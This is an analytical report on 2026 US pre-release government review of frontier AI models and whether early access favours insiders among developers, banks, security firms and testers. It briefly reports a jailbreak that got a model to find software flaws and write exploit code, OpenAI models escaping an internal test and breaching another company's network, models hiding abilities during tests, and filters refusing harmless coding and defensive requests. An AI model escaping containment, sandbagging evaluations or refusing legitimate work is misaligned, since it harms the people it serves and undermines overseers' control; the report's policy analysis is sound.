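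The order gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, it followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

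Anthropic and the department negotiated for 18 days out of public view, which five senators complained about in an August letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests, that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

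OpenAI was preparing its own launch at the time. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Information reported that Altman wrote in a memo the next day that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Bot Mutiny found the government's withheld messages about approved partners listed in the court index, and the earliest is also dated June 25.

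Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. Techopedia mentions a reported call in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. OpenAI described its decision as voluntary (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In practice, the company sent officials its customers' names, and the officials gave feedback. The preview began on June 26, and OpenAI set the general release for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

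### Whether contact with officials helped

Anthropic was one of the companies closest to the regulator, yet in June it had to shut down its two best models. It had been giving the government models to test for almost two years and had worked with officials on the June order, but it still had to comply with the shutdown without first getting a detailed explanation. Its case counts against the simplest claim about early access, that companies close to the regulator come out ahead.

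The finding that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted Fable 5 off the market, and it later helped review the findings. But companies that talk to the same officials can damage one another's products, even unintentionally.

At least one competitor outside the American system may have benefited from the shutdown. The senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after June 12, but they didn't show that the shutdown caused the rise.

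The events better fit the narrower claim that an insider in trouble does better than an outsider would. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, work on a fix with the government and have CAISI test it. It had Fable 5 back on sale in less than three weeks. A start-up with one product and no contacts might have lost its customers before it found the right official. Anthropic had not legally needed approval to launch the model, but Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

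OpenAI's experience gives this claim some support. The company showed officials its plans before launch, so it could start small, and its customers never lost a product they were already using. Anthropic had to withdraw a model three days after releasing it. But OpenAI could also learn from Anthropic's example. A fair test would need a third developer with a comparable model and no government contacts, and no such developer was part of the June events.

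Anthropic's promises after the shutdown may affect competition more than the shutdown did. It offered the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and a large amount of computing power. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires and how easily others could obtain it. An agreed scale might have led officials to a milder response than a shutdown in June, because Amazon's method would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right.

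Anthropic invited other developers to join the work, but it also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. If those rules matched Anthropic's promises, each developer might need staff to work beside government testers and a team to watch for new jailbreaks 24 hours a day. A developer with 50 employees would struggle to provide either.

Besides losing days of access, some customers got back a less useful product after the shutdown, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding work and sends them to the older Opus 4.8.

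### Open-weight developers

Neither of the government's remedies in June would work well on an open-weight model, because the developer can't switch off downloaded copies or add a new filter to them. A review before release would therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones, yet the framework reportedly leaves open models out. Officials told companies on August 4 that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

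The exemption saves open-weight developers up to 30 days, which is a real advantage for a company trying to catch up. But Nolan reports that some people think it could hurt these developers by pushing customers towards closed models that have government approval. The developers are also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. If they can't, they will have no official review to show a customer who asks for one.

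The balance depends on what cautious customers value. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French open-weight developer Mistral, told CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models because firms can use them to build their own cyber defences. Stock has a commercial interest in this claim, but if he is right, banks may care more about controlling a model than about a government assessment they can't read. CNN also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years. The survey predates the review, so it can't show whether the review has changed anyone's plans.

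Defenders gained another reason to want open models in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. According to the senators, the breached company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. Stricter filters like the one that allowed Fable 5 to return could make this problem more common.

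Open-weight developers can't count on the exemption, since officials were already considering in August whether to extend the review to them. A small developer could spend months on a model and then find that the rules had changed, with less warning than companies that meet officials regularly would get.

Some large companies may be in the best position. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit their closed models, because the review covers only state-of-the-art ones. Meta was reportedly at the briefing, so if both accounts are right, it knows the terms and doesn't yet face the delay. The same is true of Nvidia and its open-weight models. Early access doesn't always go to the companies that undergo review, which weakens the argument that it only compensates them for the burden.

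### Signs from the market

The limited evidence since June shows little sign that companies outside the talks are losing customers, struggling to raise money or falling further behind. We would expect to see those effects if early access were protecting the leading developers.

In late June, several of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, were Chinese, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Axios linked their surge in use to customers' efforts to cut costs. The ranking excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market. It also predates the August framework.

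Axios also mentioned two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. In August, CNN reported that experts put open models only months behind the most advanced closed ones. These findings may both be right, since a model can match the leaders at hacking and trail them elsewhere. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July further shook investors' confidence in the American lead, according to The Straits Times. But Chinese developers have a home market and don't depend on a White House invitation, so their success doesn't show that small American laboratories are doing well.

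Investors initially expected the government's actions to hurt the leading developers. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios in June that staged releases were "hugely bearish" because investors might value companies less if the government could delay their best products. Anthropic's valuation shows little sign of this. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in a May funding round, and Bove put its value at roughly $1 trillion the day after the controls ended, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Bove also noted that open hostility with the administration could hinder Anthropic's planned stock-market listing.

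Some newcomers could also still raise money. In the week of the August briefing, four senior Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate scientific experiments. They had seed funding from venture capital firms and Google's parent, Alphabet. But one of the four was Google's chief scientist, so their success is weak evidence that an unknown team could raise money.

The review system has not stopped the lead from changing hands among the largest developers. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to trail Anthropic's Mythos 5 slightly. By September 3, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). But both companies are insiders, and competition between them can remain fierce while everyone else finds it harder to enter.

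Release delays are hard to interpret because companies have their own reasons to wait. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases and later that month pulled the release of GPT-6.1 after security worries. Without the dates of any government review, outsiders cannot tell whether officials caused a delay or OpenAI would have chosen it anyway.

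### How far the analogy goes

The comparison with nuclear power works best for standards. The draft jailbreak scale could favour closed models much as the early reactor criteria favoured water-cooled designs. The scale comes from companies that run closed models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and tighten filters overnight. If officials adopted the scale and required fixes as fast as those Anthropic has promised, an open-weight developer would have trouble complying even if its model were no more dangerous.

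Aviation is a closer comparison when rules are vague. Mitsubishi lost two years partly because it didn't know what regulators would accept in practice, and an AI developer with no government contacts could now make the same kind of mistake. The developer would lose weeks rather than years, but a few weeks can be a large part of the time a model is the newest available.

The analogy fails on market entry because an aircraft maker needs a type certificate before it can sell its aircraft, whereas a new AI developer can release its model without prior approval. Officials may object later, as they did to Fable 5, and that threat could discourage some launches, but newcomers still have more room than they would under a licence requirement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued in August that a formal regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is an exaggeration, but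 private knowledge of the current terms will also go out of date quickly, so an insider has to keep talking to officials to stay ahead.

There is not yet enough information to tell whether frontier AI developers gain the same advantage. The government has not published how many models it has reviewed under the framework, how long the reviews took or whether any developer asked for one and did not get it. Researchers would need to know when each reviewed model was finished, given to the government and released. They would also need completion and release dates for similar models that skipped the review, and some evidence of whether customers cared about the review.

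Congress may get these records before researchers do. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House.

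## Whether chosen customers and outside testers gain over their rivals

Some companies that don't build frontier models also get early access. A bank that searches its software with an unreleased model may find a flaw months before other banks can look for it. A security company can use that time to learn how to build the model into its products. Outside testers may gain experience that makes them hard to replace.

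### Who got in

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which its announcement did not name. Members could use the Mythos Preview model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code or simulating attacks on their own systems. They would share what they learned "to the extent they're able", which left them a lot of discretion. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

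In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a rural hospital could never affect that many, but an attack on the company that supplies its software might. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, let security teams apply, and moved Glasswing's members into one of the levels. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than the Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

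OpenAI admitted more users from the start. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, it promised access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, a policy plan from the company that month called for giving trusted defenders advanced models under tighter controls, rather than restricting the models to a small approved group. This position also suited OpenAI commercially, because it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers.

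OpenAI's current service, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers its main models for common defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red offers specialised hacking models to approved organisations. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is about ten times Glasswing's membership in June, but many of the 2,000 may use only the main models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model refuses to look for weak points in live systems, SiliconANGLE reported, and users must log in with hardware security keys.

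### How access spread among banks

JPMorgan was the only bank on Glasswing's public list, but by April 10, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing Anthropic's Mythos model, with encouragement from the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026). A source quoted in Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* said Bank of America had belonged to Glasswing from the beginning. BNY told Axios in mid-April that it had early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. JPMorgan's lead over its largest competitors was therefore short, perhaps a few days, or a few weeks if it was among the partners that had used the model before the announcement.

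Gulf Times reported that some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, and expected the question to reach the Treasury. The complaint came through an anonymous source and did not specify the advantage. Regional banks waited longer. Anthropic had invited Fifth Third by June 10, nine weeks after the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026).

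Small banks waited longest for access. On April 15 their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, described Glasswing as an initiative of "large corporations". ICBA (2026) said it had contacted Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House on behalf of small banks. OpenAI first offered these banks subsidised access on September 3, almost five months after Glasswing began.

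Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that large banks were helping smaller ones in the meantime by telling them about the flaws they found. It also listed cost and a lack of computing power as barriers for small banks. A shortage of staff may be a bigger barrier than the model's price. If a scan of a small bank's code used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, it would cost $3,750 at the Preview's prices. The bank could probably afford several such scans, but a technology department of three people could not check and repair hundreds of flaws.

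Many small banks also don't own the code they depend on. ICBA's *Response to Consultation* explains that they usually get AI through outside suppliers' products and often have no direct access to the underlying model. A small bank may therefore benefit more if its software supplier gets into Glasswing than if the bank itself does.

Foreign banks complained too. On April 20, senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access to Mythos. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get it so that competition would be fair, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's head for Britain had said on April 16 that British banks would have it within about a week. They were still waiting in late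 May, according to Value the Markets' *The Cybersecurity AI Challenge Facing UK Banks and the Role of OpenAI*. Value the Markets is a minor site, but it cites the governor of the Bank of England on the delay. It also reports that OpenAI had meanwhile given nine British institutions its own hacking model.

Foreign members also risk losing access for longer than American ones. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 in June, it let selected American organisations regain access four days before it lifted the controls for everyone else.

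Supervisors outside the United States mostly asked questions. The European Central Bank and others contacted banks to find out how prepared they were, and South Korea's regulator met security officials from financial firms. American officials did more to help the banks that already had access. On the day Glasswing began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly summoned the heads of the largest banks to warn them about the model. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent complaining that the administration had cut the number of bank examiners just as the threat from AI was growing.

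On June 8 Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the heads of six large banks. In the letter, published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), she asked what standards besides importance to the financial system a bank had to meet to join Glasswing. She also asked how the banks were sharing information about the flaws they found and the fixes. Detailed answers would greatly help to show whether the chosen banks had gained an advantage over the others.

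### Finding flaws and selling products

For banks, there is much better evidence of a security benefit than of a commercial one. Reuters reported that Mythos found hundreds to thousands of low and moderate flaws and was good at combining several minor ones into a serious attack. Some banks fixed flaws in days that might once have taken them weeks. Glasswing's first 50 or so members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months. But Anthropic said the hard part was now checking, disclosing and repairing them, so the number found overstates how much safer anyone is.

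Whether a repair gives a bank an edge depends on whose code it is. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in its own payment software, fixing it protects only JPMorgan and its customers, but if the flaw is in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, the maintainers can fix it for every bank. Banks without access are worse off mainly if attackers get a similar model before they do. No bank is publicly known to have lost customers or suffered an attack because it lacked Mythos, and none appears to have used its access to launch a product.

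Security companies have a clearer commercial gain, because they can sell a better way of finding flaws. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were in Glasswing from the first day, and all three now also offer or are testing products that use OpenAI's models. In June OpenAI began letting partners use its models in their security products and services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. By September partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. OpenAI appeals to their commercial interests on its *Daybreak Defense Network* page, where it invites companies to "create differentiated offerings".

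The terms also give these partners some protection from competition. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that an approved partner's access to the models does not extend to its customers. A manufacturer that wants help from Daybreak Red but doesn't qualify itself has to hire a partner such as Accenture, IBM or PwC. A ten-person consultancy can't offer the same service unless OpenAI approves it, even if its engineers are equally good, and OpenAI does not promise to accept applicants.

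OpenAI's partners include CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet, SentinelOne and Darktrace, which compete with one another, so no single company has exclusive access to the models. The advantage goes to established security firms as a group, and small firms are the most likely to lose out. Nobody has published sales figures that would show how large the advantage is.

The developers gain as well. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its own code-scanning tool, on the same day it announced plans to build the model into partners' products (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Anthropic now supplies security companies and may also compete with them.

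### The case for a small group

Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get Mythos, but that it was right to limit access for the time being. His view carries weight because the limits probably applied to his own bank, as no European bank was then known to have the model.

The main argument against adding members is that each one gives attackers another way to reach the model. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of at least one such breach in a month is about 5% with 50 members and about 86% with 2,000. Real organisations differ, and a developer can cut off a stolen account, but the risk still grows with the number of members. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release at that level of ability and that, as far as it knew,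 no other developer did either.

A small group can also protect many outsiders if the developer chooses it well. Fifty organisations that maintain operating systems, browsers and networks can repair software that billions of people use, while fifty banks would mostly protect themselves. Protecting outsiders is therefore a good reason to admit the Linux Foundation but a weaker reason to admit a bank, unless a successful attack on that bank would spread through the financial system.

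The case for limiting access to a small group has weakened since April. Anthropic now argues that a user who receives only a suggested repair, and can't give the model instructions, poses much less risk than one with direct access. If so, developers can share the model's results with many more organisations without giving them direct access. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

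### What small operators have received

Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance meant to get security tools to community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. Small banks welcomed this. They had worried about defending themselves while large banks got early access to Mythos, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said success would depend on organisations of all sizes getting threat information and tools in time (ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026)).

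There is little public sign that CISA has obtained a covered model for any small bank, hospital or utility. Cybersecurity Dive called the agency "diminished" and described the order as a major test for it, though CISA insisted it was ready.

The government has made more progress on sharing repairs. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. A small bank could benefit without using a frontier model, because it would only need to install the repairs. But it was unclear at launch how private companies would join and how the government would protect sensitive findings, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

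Large banks may also hesitate to contribute to Gold Eagle. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* pointed out that the Treasury, which helps run Gold Eagle, had earlier promised banks that their scan results would stay private and away from regulators. A bank that fears its examiner will read about its flaws has a reason to keep them to itself, and small banks would then learn less.

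Most of the visible help has come from OpenAI. Under its September programme, the company promises $1 billion in support over about six months for organisations such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) noted that this support is credit for OpenAI's own products. A water utility can still benefit from the credit, but may have to start paying or change tools when it runs out. OpenAI did not list hospitals among its priority groups, though they could qualify as organisations with limited security resources. It also began a pilot with an information-sharing centre whose members include public hospitals, but did not disclose how many organisations were in the first group.

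In October the community bankers' association agreed with OpenAI on a "pathway" to subsidised Daybreak access and training for eligible members, according to Business News This Week's *ICBA, OpenAI Announce Strategic Alliance to Bring Frontier AI Cybersecurity Capabilities*. The announcement did not specify how many banks would qualify or when they could start. Six months after JPMorgan's access became public, small banks had a promising offer, but there was no public count of how many were using it.

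### Whether the first testers are hard to replace

The outside testers include Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete by themselves. Another is Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Only Irregular sells testing as a business, but all three compete for developers' time and early access.

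Past access helps outside testers interpret new results. After testing Mythos, the British institute judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. A new tester might run the same tests equally well but would have no earlier results of its own to compare them with. METR's measurements likewise rely on more than 2,000 hours of work by skilled people, whom it timed on the kinds of task it gives to AI models. METR has published its method, but a competitor would still need time and money to repeat the work.

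Suppose a tester needs 1,000 hours to build a set of tests and 200 hours to run it on each model. A tester that has already built its set can test the next model in 200 hours, while a newcomer needs 1,200. That is a large entry barrier, but it may not last, because the experienced tester has to build new tests once new models pass nearly all the old ones.

Security clearances are a more durable advantage where the government's own review is classified. An American company can't apply for a clearance on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A new tester may therefore need government contacts to get the work that would give it those contacts. Aircraft makers similarly need experience with the FAA before they can certify on its behalf. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that independent evaluators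 have already begun moving closer to national-security bodies.

There are good reasons to keep the number of testers small. Each tester given access to a model with reduced safeguards is another target for thieves, and testers who already know a developer's systems waste less time in a short review. But a small group can share the same blind spots, and a newcomer may try an attack that nobody else had considered.

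Developers decide how much testers see. RUSI found no agreement on how much access is enough, and noted that the European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. When a tester reports finding nothing dangerous, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the model was safe or the tester saw too little.

The AI accord signed in September will create a new market for external audits, because its signatories are to hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. They agreed on that date only four weeks beforehand, so they have very little time to compare bids and will probably choose firms they already know. The first auditors will learn how each company's internal controls work, which will help them when the contracts come up for renewal.

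Large accounting firms are obvious candidates to audit AI developers because they already check companies' internal controls. But EY, KPMG and PwC are all Daybreak partners, so they sell services that depend on OpenAI's permission. If OpenAI hired one of them as its auditor, the firm would have a commercial reason to avoid a damaging report. Testing organisations such as METR know more about the models but also depend on developers for access. Auditors may pose less risk to the public if developers cannot easily replace them after a critical report.

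## Whether early access can be given without favouring anyone

Many critics of the American AI review want officials to keep examining models before release but to stop sharing the terms with only a few companies. Five Democratic senators took this position in August, as did the 28 organisations behind the September letter. Under their approach, anyone could read the rules, and any company that met published conditions could get a review, seek early use of a model or contest a decision. Established firms would still have more money and better staff, but they would no longer gain an advantage from hearing things first or knowing the right official.

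Some of these ideas are already in a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would make large developers publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. Because it deals mainly with developers' own practices, it is more a model for an open system than a repair of the August framework. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

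### A public text with a classified annex

Officials could publish most of the framework and put the sensitive parts in a classified annex. The public part could explain how to request a review, who conducts it and what the developer has to hand over. The annex could hold the threshold, the test tasks and the results. The senators suggested the same division in their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, when they asked six senior officials for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

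This would remove much, but not all, of the head start. In the earlier invented example, a small developer lost $20 million because it learned the threshold late. If the threshold stays in the annex, that developer still has to guess it, while companies that meet officials every week can pick up hints. The government could let any developer with cleared staff read the annex, and could sponsor clearances for companies whose models are nearing the threshold. That would take time, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

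Publishing the framework would also leave officials less free to change it. They said it would change with the technology, and they would have to announce each change. But the nuclear and drug regulators regularly revise their published guidance, so this is more an inconvenience than a reason for secrecy.

### The lawsuit over the text

A pending lawsuit will test whether the government can be made to separate the public parts from the secret ones. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models, but not classified information or the thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the June order classifies only the method for deciding which models count as covered. The group asked the court to make the agencies produce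 the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

Some customers of AI companies have backed the suit. In the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), the head of a company that makes AI software for trial lawyers supported faster disclosure. Rothrock was not neutral, because the company had brought its own case against the government in June. But the complaint identifies a real problem for such businesses, which cannot tell whether a supplier or a competitor has privileged access to a model.

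In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government refused it on October 30, 84 days after the original request. According to Bot Mutiny, officials said that no part of the 60 pages was "reasonably segregable", the legal term for material an agency can release once it has removed the exempt parts. That is a strong claim, because the framework's basic terms, such as the 30-day review, are in a public executive order.

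The government cited three exemptions to withhold the framework itself. One covers national security, and another relies on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats. The third protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president, which does not easily apply to a finished document that officials had gone over with outside companies. The government pointed to a draft executive order dated May 24 for the legal authority behind the scheme, and withheld that order too.

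By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these exemptions in the documents it reviewed. A judge may read the withheld pages in private before deciding, but American courts usually give agencies a lot of leeway on national security. Even a successful lawsuit could come too late to help competitors. Protect Democracy argued that the information could be out of date within weeks, because developers release new models so often. If officials later rewrote the framework, someone would have to request the new version. A standing duty to publish would help competitors far more than one successful lawsuit.

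### Whether a public threshold helps attackers

The strongest objection to openness is that if everyone knows how much hacking skill triggers a review, a developer can aim just below that level, and a hostile government learns what worries American officials. Protect Democracy avoided this objection by leaving the thresholds out of its request, but anyone who wants small developers to have the same information as large ones has to answer it.

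Whether the threshold works depends on how a developer stays below it. If the developer really makes the model worse at hacking, the public is safer and the threshold has worked. The danger is that a model could do badly on the test but still hack well when an attacker uses it. Officials can guard against this by publishing the threshold and some practice tasks while keeping the real tasks secret and replacing them often.

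Suppose the government reviews any model that solves at least 50 of 100 secret tasks. A developer's model solves 48% of similar practice tasks. Because the result depends partly on which tasks come up, the model has about a 38% chance of reaching 50. To get that chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the model's success rate to about 41%. These figures assume that success on each task is independent of the others, which is only roughly true. So a developer that wants to avoid review needs a safety margin even if it knows the threshold.

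Even with secret tasks, a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, or testers may fail to draw out its full abilities. Keeping the threshold secret does not solve these problems either. Attackers gain much more from a list of unrepaired flaws than from knowing the threshold at which a review begins. A foreign intelligence service might learn something from the exact threshold. The resulting harm is hard to estimate from outside, and it is the best remaining argument for publishing a range instead.

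Congress could also use a threshold that is easier to check. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It counts any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. But computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not use it to cover a dangerous model that someone had learned to train with fewer operations.

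### Criteria for trusted partners

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that trusted-partner status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation deserves it. Liu wants the standards institute NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

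One published criterion might be that an organisation maintains software that at least 100 hospitals depend on. A small supplier of hospital software could then see that it qualified, even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. Published criteria would remove the advantage that developers' existing customers have now, but only if organisations could also apply directly to the government.

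Someone would have to check the applications, and a longer list of partners gives thieves more accounts to attack. The criteria could also be slanted. For example, requiring ten years of classified work would look neutral but exclude nearly every young security company. Under the order, the developer and the government choose partners together, so a developer could presumably still refuse an applicant that met every condition.

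Protect Democracy also wants the partners' names published. That would show competitors which organisations had the model early, but it would show attackers too. The government could instead publish how many partners it had approved in each industry, how many were small and how many applicants it had turned down. These figures would reveal a pattern of favouritism without identifying the partners.

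### Assessors from outside

Liu also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. For that check, Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

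This would make it harder for a developer to benefit from a friendly relationship with the officials who decide. Liu concedes that another stage would take time and money. The centres are also less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. The NSA sponsors one of the centres Liu names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking the work of its main customer.

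The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department license private verification organisations to assess the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. It would lose the licence if it stopped being independent. Large developers would also have to arrange yearly audits, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer could still pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to please it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

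Licensing could also create new insiders, since the first organisations to get a licence would gain experience that later applicants lacked. The Commerce Department could reduce this advantage by publishing the plans it accepted, with trade secrets removed.

Before the June order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, suggested a simpler protection, under which reviewers would step aside when their agency was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement case with the company under review. This rule is sensible for an individual reviewer but would be awkward for a whole agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, so a strict reading of the rule could have excluded the NSA from any review of Anthropic's models.

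### Notice, deadlines and appeals

In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, according to Protect Democracy. Anthropic then got the models back on the market through private negotiation. The senators asked the administration what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and how it could appeal. They also asked the administration to treat developers consistently when their models had similar abilities.

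A published procedure would give a start-up the same route that Anthropic had to improvise. However, giving notice before acting can be dangerous if people are already misusing a model. In an emergency, officials could act at once and then hold a hearing within, say, five days, compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's negotiations took.

The senators also asked how officials record the changes they tell a company to make, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls. If officials published the general lesson from each case, other developers could learn which fixes had been enough, much as device makers did from the FDA's guidance.

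Deadlines make it less useful for a company to know whom to call when a review stalls, but they also put pressure on the reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considered a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if the centre missed the deadline. The institute warned that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If the centre could test three models at a time and five arrived in the same week, two would have to wait or go untested. Officials could still favour a familiar company by testing its model first, unless they had to test models in order of arrival.

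The FRONTIER Act would give more notice of changes to the rules themselves. Officials would have to invite public comment on new regulations, and a new coverage threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Everyone would get that notice, which is about twice the lead that companies at the August briefing had by the end of October.

### Sharing the test methods

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to keep a public catalogue of its test methods and findings, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could endanger the public. A developer outside the review could then run similar tests on its own model, and a new testing company would not have to start from scratch. CAISI would have to start publishing again and keep writing new secret tasks.

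A catalogue is cheaper than giving every developer a full government review, but it does not replace one. A bank may trust a government test more than a start-up's own report, even if both used the same method. The same group also proposed that federal contracts require a completed government review and approval for release. If officials also chose which developers to review, a developer they left out could lose the government as a customer. The proposal is fair only if every developer that wants federal business can get its model reviewed on time.

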